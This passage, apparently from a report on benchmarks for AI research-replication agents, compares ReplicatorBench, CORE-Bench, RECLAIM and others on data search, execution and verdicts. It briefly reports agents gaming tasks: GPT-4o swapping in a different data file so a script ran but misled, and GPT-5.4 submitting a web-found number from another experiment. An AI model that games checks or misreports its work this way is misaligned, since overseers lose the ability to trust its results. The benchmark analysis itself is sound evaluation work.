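The easy condition is close to reproduction because the data, though new compared with the original study, are the same data the human replicators used. When the code is also the replicators' own, the agent is reproducing their replication. The hard condition is similarly close to reimplementation. Replication differs from both tasks partly because it involves choosing data and deciding whether they are a fair test. The agent does this when it searches and plans, but its choices there don't determine which data it analyzes.

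### How often the agents found the humans' sources

The agent starts the search with the paper and the claim, but no list of candidate sources. Its instructions explain the difference between reproduction and replication and tell it to find every address needed to test the claim on a new sample. For example, if the original data came from a one-off survey, the agent should look for a later wave of a similar survey.

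GPT-5 found at least one of the sources the humans had used in 12 of 19 studies (63.16%), and all of them in 3 (15.79%). The table compares these results with the later stages, using the 19-study version so that all four models are compared on the same studies.

| Model | Found at least one source | Found every source | Execution score | Verdicts matching the humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 96.2 | 15 of 19 |
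| o3 | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 96.3 | 11 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 | 88.3 | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 67.6 | 7 of 19 |

The models differ much less in search than in execution. GPT-5's small lead in search may come from listing more links. Based on the published percentages, it returned about 276 links for the 19 studies, and 19 of those links matched a human source. GPT-4o returned about 65 links, of which 14 matched. A researcher using GPT-5's list would check roughly 15 links for each match.

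Models that OpenAI had adapted for web search did no better. The search version of GPT-5 found at least one source in 3 cases, compared with 12 for the ordinary model with a search tool. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the adapted models look for broadly relevant pages, and so return plausible ones that are not the official source.

The studies also differ in how many sources they need. The 19 studies have more than four addresses each on average, and an agent that finds three out of four gets no credit for finding them all. This rule is reasonable in some cases, such as the bus study, where unemployment figures are useless without a list of the towns that made buses free. In other cases, two addresses may lead to the same data, or one may lead to a control variable the analysis could do without.

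The result of 3 out of 19 is hard to judge because Nguyen and colleagues did not have a second human team repeat the search. They did measure human performance on the reading task, where annotators scored 72.1 and GPT-5 scored 66.6. That gap was small partly because trained people also disagreed about what to write down. Two human teams looking for new data on the same claim might well choose different sources too.

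### Running the analysis and reaching a verdict

In the June version, GPT-5 has an execution score of 95.14 and agrees with the human verdict in 30 of 39 cases (76.92%). The execution score is the average share of ten checklist items that GPT-5 completed, such as identifying the necessary packages, running the code and saving the output. An agent could complete all ten and still run the wrong analysis.

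o3's execution score was as high as GPT-5's on the original 19 studies, but o3 matched only 11 verdicts.

Verdict scores should also be compared with a baseline, since there are only two possible answers. Fourteen of the 19 human verdicts were the same, so an agent that always gave that answer would have been right 14 times. GPT-5 was right 15 times, but its average recall of 85.7% across the two verdicts implies that it got all five of the rarer verdicts right, along with 10 of the other 14. An agent that always gave the more common answer would have missed all five. The other three models each matched fewer than 14 of the human verdicts.

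When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the code, GPT-5 wrote better plans but did worse at interpretation and agreed with the human verdict less often. The plans probably improved because the agent had to explore the data before writing an analysis, which gave it more to say about them. The later scores fell because it had to write code that ran and followed the original method. Human SCORE analysts also did worse without the authors' code, though they were reproducing results from the original data.

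### Translating the code into Python

Much of the code in ReplicatorBench is in R or other languages, and for the main results the agents first had to translate it into Python. Nguyen and colleagues also ran three models with the code in its original language. The verdict score in the table is an F1 score that gives both verdicts equal weight, where 100 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Execution, original language | Execution, Python | Verdict, original language | Verdict, Python |
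|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 74.1 | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| o3 | 69.0 | 95.1 | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 94.4 | 74.5 | 84.2 |

Translation helped all three models, mainly because they no longer had to install other languages and their libraries. In CORE-Bench, by contrast, agents did worse when they replaced the original code than when they repaired it. One reason may be that CORE-Bench requires a particular number, while ReplicatorBench requires a yes or no. A translation that changes a coefficient from 0.41 to 0.43 would fail on CORE-Bench but usually pass on ReplicatorBench.

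Translation can also introduce errors that go unnoticed. In one study, the original R script read a file called data_clean_5pct. GPT-4o's Python version didn't load any data, so it crashed. GPT-4o then fixed the crash by loading data_clean, a different file in the same folder. The new script ran without errors but led to the wrong conclusion. GPT-5's interpretation score fell from 91 to 78 with Python, even though its execution and verdict scores rose.

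Setup still caused errors, but mostly for the older model. An automated count of errors in the logs found 193 for GPT-4o and 38 for GPT-5. The biggest drop was in loading and reading data, where errors fell from 124 to 6. Setup errors fell only from 35 to 21.

### What if the agent had to use its own data?

The simplest way to combine search and verdict is to multiply them, as in the formula for multi-step tasks. GPT-5 found every human source in 3 of 19 cases and matched the human verdict in 30 of 39, which gives:

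3/19 × 30/39 ≈ 0.12

This 12% illustrates how much the supplied data could matter, but it is not an estimate of GPT-5's end-to-end success rate. The two fractions come from different samples because 20 of the 39 studies had no search test. This makes little difference, since using the verdicts from the 19-study version gives 3/19 × 15/19, or 12.5%.

The other problems are more serious. Multiplying the fractions assumes that success at the search is unrelated to success at the analysis, but some claims are probably easier at both stages. In the 19-study version, GPT-5 could have succeeded at both stages in as many as 3 cases or in none. The search score is also very uncertain with so few cases, since finding every source in 3 of 19 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 40%.

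The calculation also counts a valid data set as a failure if the humans didn't use it, and it requires the agent to find every source, though some studies might need only one. If one source were always enough, the result would be 12/19 × 30/39, or 49%. The result therefore depends more on what counts as a successful search than on any later step.

In a true end-to-end test, an agent could also agree with the humans by luck. An agent with unsuitable data still has to say whether the claim passed, and its verdict will sometimes match theirs. A benchmark that let agents use their own data would therefore need to check the data as well as the verdict.

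AstaBench provides a measured example of errors adding up. Its hardest research tasks require agents to obtain or build a data set, implement a method, run experiments and write a report. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports that average success on individual steps reached about 70%, but no published agent completed more than 3% of the tasks in full. A typical task has eight steps. If each had an independent 70% chance of success, an agent would complete all eight about 6% of the time. These rates can't be applied to ReplicatorBench, because the tasks are in AI research and one of the two best results came from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

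### Does matching web addresses measure retrieval?

ReplicatorBench grades the search by comparing the agent's links with the addresses in the human team's plan. Because one source can have several entry pages, the benchmark accepts any address on a list of equivalents. This rule is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient.

The scoring is too strict when the agent finds a good source that the humans didn't use. Suppose the human team for the bus study took its unemployment figures from a national statistics office, and the agent found the same figures on the European Union's statistics site. The agent would get no credit. It would also get no credit for choosing a different country where the test would be equally fair.

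The scoring is too generous when the agent finds only the right website. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the source humans used is a folder of county population totals on a US Census Bureau server, but the server's front page also counts as correct. An agent that gave this address may not have identified which of the server's many files to use. The agent also doesn't have to download anything, so a link to data behind an application form counts as much as a link to an open file.

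Other tests of data search have similar problems. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) presents a benchmark of 21,272 queries about NASA data. The correct answers are the data sets that a published paper cited, so another data set that would have served the same purpose counts as wrong. *Scientific Data Skills* (2026) describes a smaller test in which reviewers removed 16 ambiguous queries and kept 104 that each had one verified answer. This makes the grading fairer but removes the cases that most resemble replication, where several data sets might be suitable and the researcher has to judge which is best.

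A better evaluation would accept any data set that allows a fair test of the claim. The data would have to be independent of the original sample, contain the variables in the claim, and cover a population to which the claim should apply. The agent would also have to obtain the files, or correctly explain what permission it needs. Experts would have to judge unfamiliar choices, much as SCORE's reviewers judged the human teams' plans. That would take more work than matching addresses, but it should be manageable with 19 studies.

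The test could then run each analysis twice, once with the agent's own data and once with the prepared data. The difference between the two verdict scores would show how much the search errors matter, which ReplicatorBench can't show now.

### Finding data that an agent can use

The four models tested in ReplicatorBench date from 2024 and 2025. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) reports that Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard has accepted the benchmark, so newer models may soon have scores. Several 2026 studies give some idea of how well agents find and obtain data, though none repeats ReplicatorBench's task.

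In *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026), Chen, Alrashed and colleagues at Google tested search without fixing the right answer in advance. They gave two agents 58 short queries, such as "air quality baltimore", and graded each link on whether it was relevant, whether a program could download the data, and what kind of page it led to. Both agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. One searched the open web, and the other searched Google's index of 90 million data sets whose publishers had labeled them in a standard format.

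| | Open web | Index of labeled data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 56 of 58 | 40 of 58 |
| Links returned | 164 | 112 |
| Highly relevant | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| Downloadable in a machine-readable form | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Met all three criteria | 28.0% | 46.4% |

The open-web agent found relevant pages just as reliably, but many of them did not lead directly to data. About a fifth of its links went to articles, reports and similar pages that discussed data, and 8.5% went to portals where the user would have to search again. ReplicatorBench's rule can hide this difference because it may accept the front page of the right site.

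The 28.0% figure probably understates how many links were useful. To meet all three criteria, a link had to lead to a catalog page with a full description of the data, so a direct link to a relevant spreadsheet would fail. The agents were also limited to their search tool, and would presumably have done better if they could have opened a portal and kept looking.

Chen and colleagues also discuss paywalls and logins. They propose that an agent check that a data set is suitable, identify what is blocking access, and then ask a person for the payment or login details. They did not test this, and it would not help with data that only researchers at certified institutions may use, such as some of the data SCORE's teams wanted.

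### When the original materials are missing

*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence on access, although its system looks for the original replication package, not new data. The system extracts links from a paper, downloads the package from public archives, repairs the code and runs it. Claude directs the process, while fixed programs do the calculations. People reviewed the failures and added rules as problems came up, so this is not a test of an unaided agent.

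Xu and Yang applied the system to 384 papers published from 2010 to 2025 in three leading political science journals. Only 251 of the papers (65%) had an accessible package. The system fully reproduced 237 of those, which is 94.4% of the papers with accessible packages and 61.7% of all 384. In a separate test on 67 papers that an earlier project had worked through by hand, the system succeeded with 55, and every failure was due to an unavailable archive.

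In both tests, most of the failures came from materials that nobody could download, so a better search would not have helped. Xu and Yang estimate that the share of fully reproducible papers rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after the journals began requiring authors to share their materials. Access to these materials depends on what authors and journals do, so improvements in AI alone won't change it much.

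### Collecting new data for an old claim

The closest example to ReplicatorBench's full task is an audit of a single paper. In January 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall had Claude Code extend a 2020 study of voting by mail that he had coauthored. The original covered elections in California, Utah and Washington up to 2018, and the agent had to collect results for 2020, 2022 and 2024. It took less than an hour, with very little supervision. Graham Straus then collected the same data by hand, and he and Hall reported the comparison in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026).

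Claude Code collected accurate data. It correctly dated the adoption of a new voting law in 29 of 30 California counties, and Straus had at first made the same mistake about the other one. For elections that both covered, their vote share and turnout figures had a correlation above 0.999. Claude Code took the presidential results from a different website than Straus did, so a rule that compares web addresses could have marked its search as a failure even though the data was nearly identical.

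The bigger problem was that Claude Code didn't collect the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, or California's 2021 recall election. Straus had 611 county-level results and Claude Code had 349 of them, or 57%. Claude Code also had 29 results that Straus left out, from a Utah race with no Democratic candidate.

The omissions barely changed the findings. In the main analysis, Claude Code estimated that universal voting by mail raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points, and Straus estimated 0.4. Most of the missing races were in states where every county already voted by mail, so they contained little information about the effect of switching. Missing 43% of the data could have seriously distorted the results of another study.

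How to classify California's counties from 2020 affected the estimate more than the missing data did. The original study treated a California county as having universal voting by mail once it adopted the state's new voting law. But in 2020 California began sending every voter a ballot, whether or not their county had adopted the law. Claude Code did the clerical work of finding the adoption dates well, but it continued to use them after this change. Recognizing that they no longer showed which counties had universal voting by mail required judgment. When Straus instead counted every California county as voting by mail from 2020, his estimate rose from 0.4 to 0.9 points.

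This is only one paper, and its conditions were favorable. The agent had the original data and code, public election results and step-by-step instructions. It was only adding years to an existing data set, so this was what SCORE called a hybrid replication. The agent kept poor records of how it had collected the data, so someone without Straus's independently collected data would have had trouble checking its work.

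### From a source to a finished data set

Agents can also find data and build usable data sets without supervision. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a system that searches for public records, turns them into prediction tasks and publishes the results. The system ran for about 82 hours in November 2026 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Of the candidate sources it found, 54 passed the search stage and 18 became complete data sets. The system published 14, at about $2.74 each.

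Most of the losses came after the search. The system set aside 37 of the 54 candidates, and 35 of those had never produced a working data set. The search stage had already checked the download links, field definitions and terms of use, so finding an accessible source was much easier than turning it into a clean table. The system's design caused part of the difficulty, because the model that wrote the code could not run it while writing.

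The task is easier than replication in one important way, because the system could choose any suitable public data and switch sources if one proved difficult. An agent testing a particular claim may have few sources to choose from.

The published data sets also contained errors that the automated checks had missed. One data set followed companies that had won a first research grant, to predict which would win a second. Its documentation states that no information about the outcome affects which companies are included, but the code dropped companies whose later grant records were unclear. The model that reviewed the data set was given the code but not that statement, and it approved the data set. A separate agent still completed a prediction experiment with the data. In a replication, a mistake like this could change the verdict without causing an error message. ReplicatorBench's prepared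 data would prevent it.

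## Whether removing the work makes a score more or less valid

Prepared data would prevent such mistakes, but it would also hide how often agents make them. Whether that matters depends on what the designers want to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls a task valid if an agent can solve it when and only when it has the ability being tested.

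Suppose a benchmark supplies the bus study's data and code in a working environment. By this definition, the score is a valid measure of whether an agent can run a script and read the right coefficient, because an agent with those skills won't fail over a missing library. But it is not a valid measure of whether the agent can replicate the study, since an agent that could never have found the unemployment figures can still pass.

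### Reasons to supply the work

As Alizadeh and colleagues argue, a failure is easier to attribute to the agent when a person has already got the result from the same materials. Screening doesn't make that attribution certain, since an audit found errors in a third of CORE-Bench's tasks. A failure can also result from both broken test software and the agent's poor response to it. In one CORE-Bench v1.1 task, Nadgir and colleagues found that links to the data pointed to the wrong place, so GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found an empty folder. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. In the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 noticed the bad links, recreated them and passed.

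Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about outside services, citing a benchmark of web tasks in which capable agents failed because websites limited how many requests they could make. A dead link or a withdrawn package can also cause a capable agent to fail a replication test.

Human replicators have to deal with dead links too, which is a good reason to keep that work in the test when the file still exists somewhere else. If the bus authors' web address has stopped working but the journal has a copy of the code, finding the copy is part of the job. If no copy exists, nobody could pass, so a failure is not evidence about the agent's ability.

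Designers can keep some impossible tasks by making "not available" the correct answer, as Alizadeh and colleagues did, but too many of these tasks would reward agents for giving up. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent using GPT-4o. It passed because some requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as refusing them.

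Another argument for preparation is that it makes testing cheap and repeatable. SUPER limits its tasks to ten minutes of computing without a GPU, and its experts' solutions give the same answer each time, so a program can grade the results. RECLAIM's runs, by contrast, cost $12 each, not including grading. However, most of SUPER's savings come from choosing small experiments with known answers, which doesn't require doing the setup for the agent. CORE-Bench, for example, uses the same answers whether or not it supplies an environment.

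SUPER also points out that agents rarely finish a long task, so developers learn little from end-to-end scores about what has improved. A researcher has often written and run most of the code before asking a coding assistant for help with one error. SUPER's smaller problems resemble that situation, so a conditional score is the realistic one for that use.

Finally, preparation keeps scores comparable over time. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark comes out and avoiding websites that change. Otherwise, an agent tested in 2027 might do worse than one tested in 2026 only because a library was no longer available.

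Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it each year from new papers. New papers make memorization less likely, but they also make scores harder to compare across years. Designers could publish both a fixed set of papers and a new one. They could also store copies of the relevant websites and software libraries, so that every agent has to search and install for itself but works from the same material.

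### Reasons to leave the work in

Salunkhe and colleagues object to benchmarks that include only papers whose code is public and already runs, because these provide no evidence about other papers. Nguyen and colleagues add that if every paper in a test is reproducible, the test can't show whether an agent would recognize one that isn't. CORE-Bench's designers saw no need to include irreproducible papers, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well agents run working code.

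These objections apply to selecting papers rather than to supplying materials, but in practice supplying a working environment requires selecting papers whose code works.

Selection matters more if it removes the hardest part of the job. SUPER cites a study in which both novice and advanced researchers found setting up the code the hardest part of reproducing an experiment. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that fragile environments may be a bigger barrier to automated reproduction than the analysis. RECLAIM is evidence against this for recent machine-learning papers, since installation was the main cause of failure in only 6% of its runs. Setup probably matters most for old or unusual software, which screening tends to exclude.

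Supplied files can also leak answers. Nadgir and colleagues found this with stored results in CORE-Bench, and Alizadeh and colleagues found it with the papers' PDFs. Designers can reduce the problem by deleting such files or blocking the agent's access to them.

Giving agents unprepared materials doesn't prevent leaks either. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published results. A pilot test with the original repositories exposed shortcuts. Preparing the materials made the benchmark's scores more valid, because the final version runs each task in a container built from a reproduction that a person had verified and keeps the test data away from the agent.

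A third problem is that some benchmarks correct an agent's work partway through. When ReplicatorBench replaces the data an agent found, the later scores don't reflect the damage from search errors or the agent's ability to notice and fix them. SUPER describes end-to-end completion as the ideal goal, even though it also tests agents on smaller problems.

Conditional scores are also easy to misread. Alizadeh and colleagues warn that their accuracies apply only to complete and executable materials. Yet they compare Claude Code's 93.4% with earlier best scores of 27% on PaperBench and 36.6% on REPRO-Bench, and credit the improvement to a shift from general-purpose agents to specialized coding agents. PaperBench withholds the authors' code, and in REPRO-Bench, agents rate packages that nobody had screened for reproducibility. Better agents surely account for some of the difference, but we can't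 tell how much from this comparison.

The term "end-to-end" adds to the confusion. Salunkhe and colleagues use it for RECLAIM's reproduction tasks, though the agent receives checked links. Nguyen and colleagues use it for ReplicatorBench, though its agents analyze data they didn't find. Clearer labels would solve this problem without changing the tests.

### Four ways to measure what the supplied work is worth

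Instead of arguing about how much supplied work matters, researchers can measure it. The existing benchmarks offer four designs.

| Design | Example | What it measures | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several levels of help on the same papers | CORE-Bench | The combined effect of everything withheld between two levels | Several things change at once, including the instructions |
| Tiers of different papers | RECLAIM | Success on papers as their authors released them | The papers differ in more than their artifacts |
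| Gradual deletion within a repository | AutoExperiment | How quickly success falls as more code goes missing | Papers with many functions dominate the larger deletions |
| Replacing a stage's output with a correct one | SUPER, ReplicatorBench | Success at later stages from a correct starting point | The replacement may be cleaner than the agent's own work |

Using the same papers at every level of help gives the most direct evidence that the help itself changed the score. But the result applies only to the agents and papers tested. For example, the help that raised GPT-4o's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points would add little for newer agents.

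Tiers give a better estimate of how an agent would do on a real collection of papers, once readers weight each tier by its share of that collection. Salunkhe and colleagues made the tiers nearly equal in size because a proportional sample would have included only about a dozen papers without code, too few to measure an agent's success rate on them precisely.

Deleting a repository's code gradually shows whether an agent's success rate declines steadily or drops sharply after the first few deletions. This method works only on repositories that already run, and the remaining code contains hints that an agent would not have if a paper came with no code.

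Replacement is the best design for finding out which stage holds an agent back, provided that the researchers test the agent both with and without it. Suppose an agent reaches the right verdict on 40 of 100 claims with data it found itself, and on 70 with prepared data. The difference of 30 verdicts is then due to bad or missing data. If the prepared files were also cleaner, some of that difference comes from data cleaning rather than the search.

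Neither existing benchmark quite does this. ReplicatorBench includes only a run with prepared data. SUPER has both whole tasks and smaller problems, but each smaller problem isolates a single difficulty, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of any particular stage. Replacement also assumes that the designers know the correct output, which is easier to determine for a software environment than for new data.

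### How supplying setup can reverse a ranking

Supplying part of the work can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agents A and B both receive a study's code and data. A completes the setup 90% of the time and, when setup succeeds, completes the analysis 70% of the time. B completes the setup 50% of the time and, when setup succeeds, completes the analysis 90% of the time.

| | Setup | Analysis after setup | Score if setup is supplied | Score if the agent does both |
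|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

B leads A by 20 points when the test provides a working environment but trails by 18 when it doesn't. The ranking reverses because A's setup rate is 1.8 times B's (0.9 / 0.5), while B's analysis rate is only about 1.3 times A's (0.9 / 0.7). B would need a setup rate of 0.7 to tie A on the test without a working environment.

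Both tests are correct, but they would lead buyers to choose different agents. A journal that requires authors to submit a working container should choose B, while one that accepts ordinary folders of code should choose A. A journal could also have A do the setup and B the analysis. If B works as well in environments that A built, the pair would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, which you couldn't predict from either agent's overall score.

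RECLAIM may contain a real case of two models changing rank. DeepSeek-V4-Flash led Muse Spark 1.2 on papers whose authors had released everything, but trailed it by one paper when there was no code. A one-paper lead could easily be due to chance.

### Checking a journal's replication packages

A journal editor already has the authors' package, so a benchmark for journal checks can supply code and data. It should not supply an environment unless the journal requires one from authors. It should include packages as authors submit them, even broken ones, because the check is meant to find those.

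The editor needs to know how often the agent misses a bad package and how often it rejects a good one. PaperRepro, the system built on GPT-4o, flagged 17 of the 20 irreproducible papers in REPRO-Bench but also 32 of the other 92. Suppose a journal receives 100 packages, of which 15 are irreproducible, roughly the share that failed in the Institute for Replication's checks. At PaperRepro's rates, it would flag about 13 of the 15 bad packages and 30 of the 85 good ones, so only about three in ten of its flags would be right.

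Newer agents would probably do better, but an accuracy score from screened papers can't show by how much. For instance, SocSci-Repro-Bench's 93.4% shows that an agent can usually run a sound package, which should reduce false alarms, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would notice a coding error that changes the conclusion.

An editor with staff also has to decide how much staff time to set aside. Nadgir and colleagues' experiment is more useful for this than a benchmark score because it measured how long people took with an agent and how often they had to step in. Nadgir and colleagues also deliberately included two papers that earlier checkers had not fully reproduced.

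### Replicating claims on new data

The score a replication team needs depends on how much work it wants to delegate. A team that has already found and approved its data can use scores from ReplicatorBench's later stages as a guide to whether an agent could do the analysis. Of the 39 human verdicts in the full benchmark, 20 are successes and 19 are failures, so GPT-5's 77% agreement is well above the 51% an agent would get by always predicting success.

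A team that wants to hand an entire replication to an agent needs a score from agents that found their own data. The test should also include claims for which no suitable data exist, since an agent that always finds something to analyze could produce confident verdicts from irrelevant data. ReplicatorBench doesn't provide such a score.

### Judging how far AI can automate AI research

Replication scores also appear in debates about how soon AI systems could do AI research by themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of this automation and its effects. One, which they consider a leading indicator, is performance on tests of research skills, including replication. They think rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but perhaps not how far away it is. Real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and needs more coordination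 than benchmark tasks.

They divide AI research into generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Replication tests cover parts of the last three. Even a benchmark that supplies only the paper gives the agent an idea that somebody else chose and strong evidence that it works, neither of which a researcher trying something new has.

Supplying an environment may matter less for this use than for checking old papers. People at an AI company mostly work with current code that their colleagues maintain, so a test that requires getting software from 2011 running could understate how useful the agent would be there. Withholding the method's code is more relevant, since nobody has written the code for a new idea.

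Company records of real work provide a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents are changing the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users.

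These tasks are more realistic than a benchmark's, but the success rates also depend on which tasks researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed. In an invented example, an agent completes 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks make up 26% of what researchers delegate, the agent's overall success rate is 23%. If they make up 72%, it is 46%, although the agent is no better. Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, and better models probably explain much of the real increase, but the published rates don't show how much came from changes in task choice.

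Changes in what people delegate don't affect a benchmark with fixed tasks, so benchmark scores and success rates on delegated work are best used together. If both rise, changes in delegation are a less likely explanation. Neither measures the quality of an agent's ideas very well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment. The researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

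Chan and colleagues also recommend comparing agents working alone, people working alone and people working with agents. If people with agents do clearly better than agents alone, people are still contributing. No score alone determines when automation has gone too far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues set no threshold at which their measures should trigger limits.

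### What a replication score should come with

Zhu and colleagues turned their advice into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. For replication tests, that advice and the cases above suggest that a published score should come with the following information:

- Everything the agent received, including hints in the instructions. When SUPER's experts had to make a choice that a task left open, the designers added the choice to the task description. This made the grading fair but also removed a decision that a replicator would normally face.
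- How many papers and tasks the designers excluded, and why. Readers can then recalculate the score with some of the exclusions counted as failures. The list should include tasks that the designers removed after seeing the agents' results.
- What the agent could do online, which sites were off limits and how the designers checked. GPT-5.4's search for published results in CORE-Bench shows why permission to install software should be listed separately from permission to search the web.
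- The model, the scaffold and its version, and the prompt.
- Limits on time, computing and spending, the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt.
- A human baseline under the same conditions, with the same files, time and internet access. Chan and colleagues add that it should state how skilled the people were. The designers of *Automating ML for Science* followed the checklist and name the lack of a human baseline as their main gap.

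A short description of a SocSci-Repro-Bench result might read: "Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of 221 questions correctly, averaged over three runs. It received the authors' code and data and a list of the main scripts. People had already reproduced all the results except ten that were impossible to reproduce. The agent could install packages but could not search the web or read the papers." A complete description would add the time limit and the score of people who started with the same folders.
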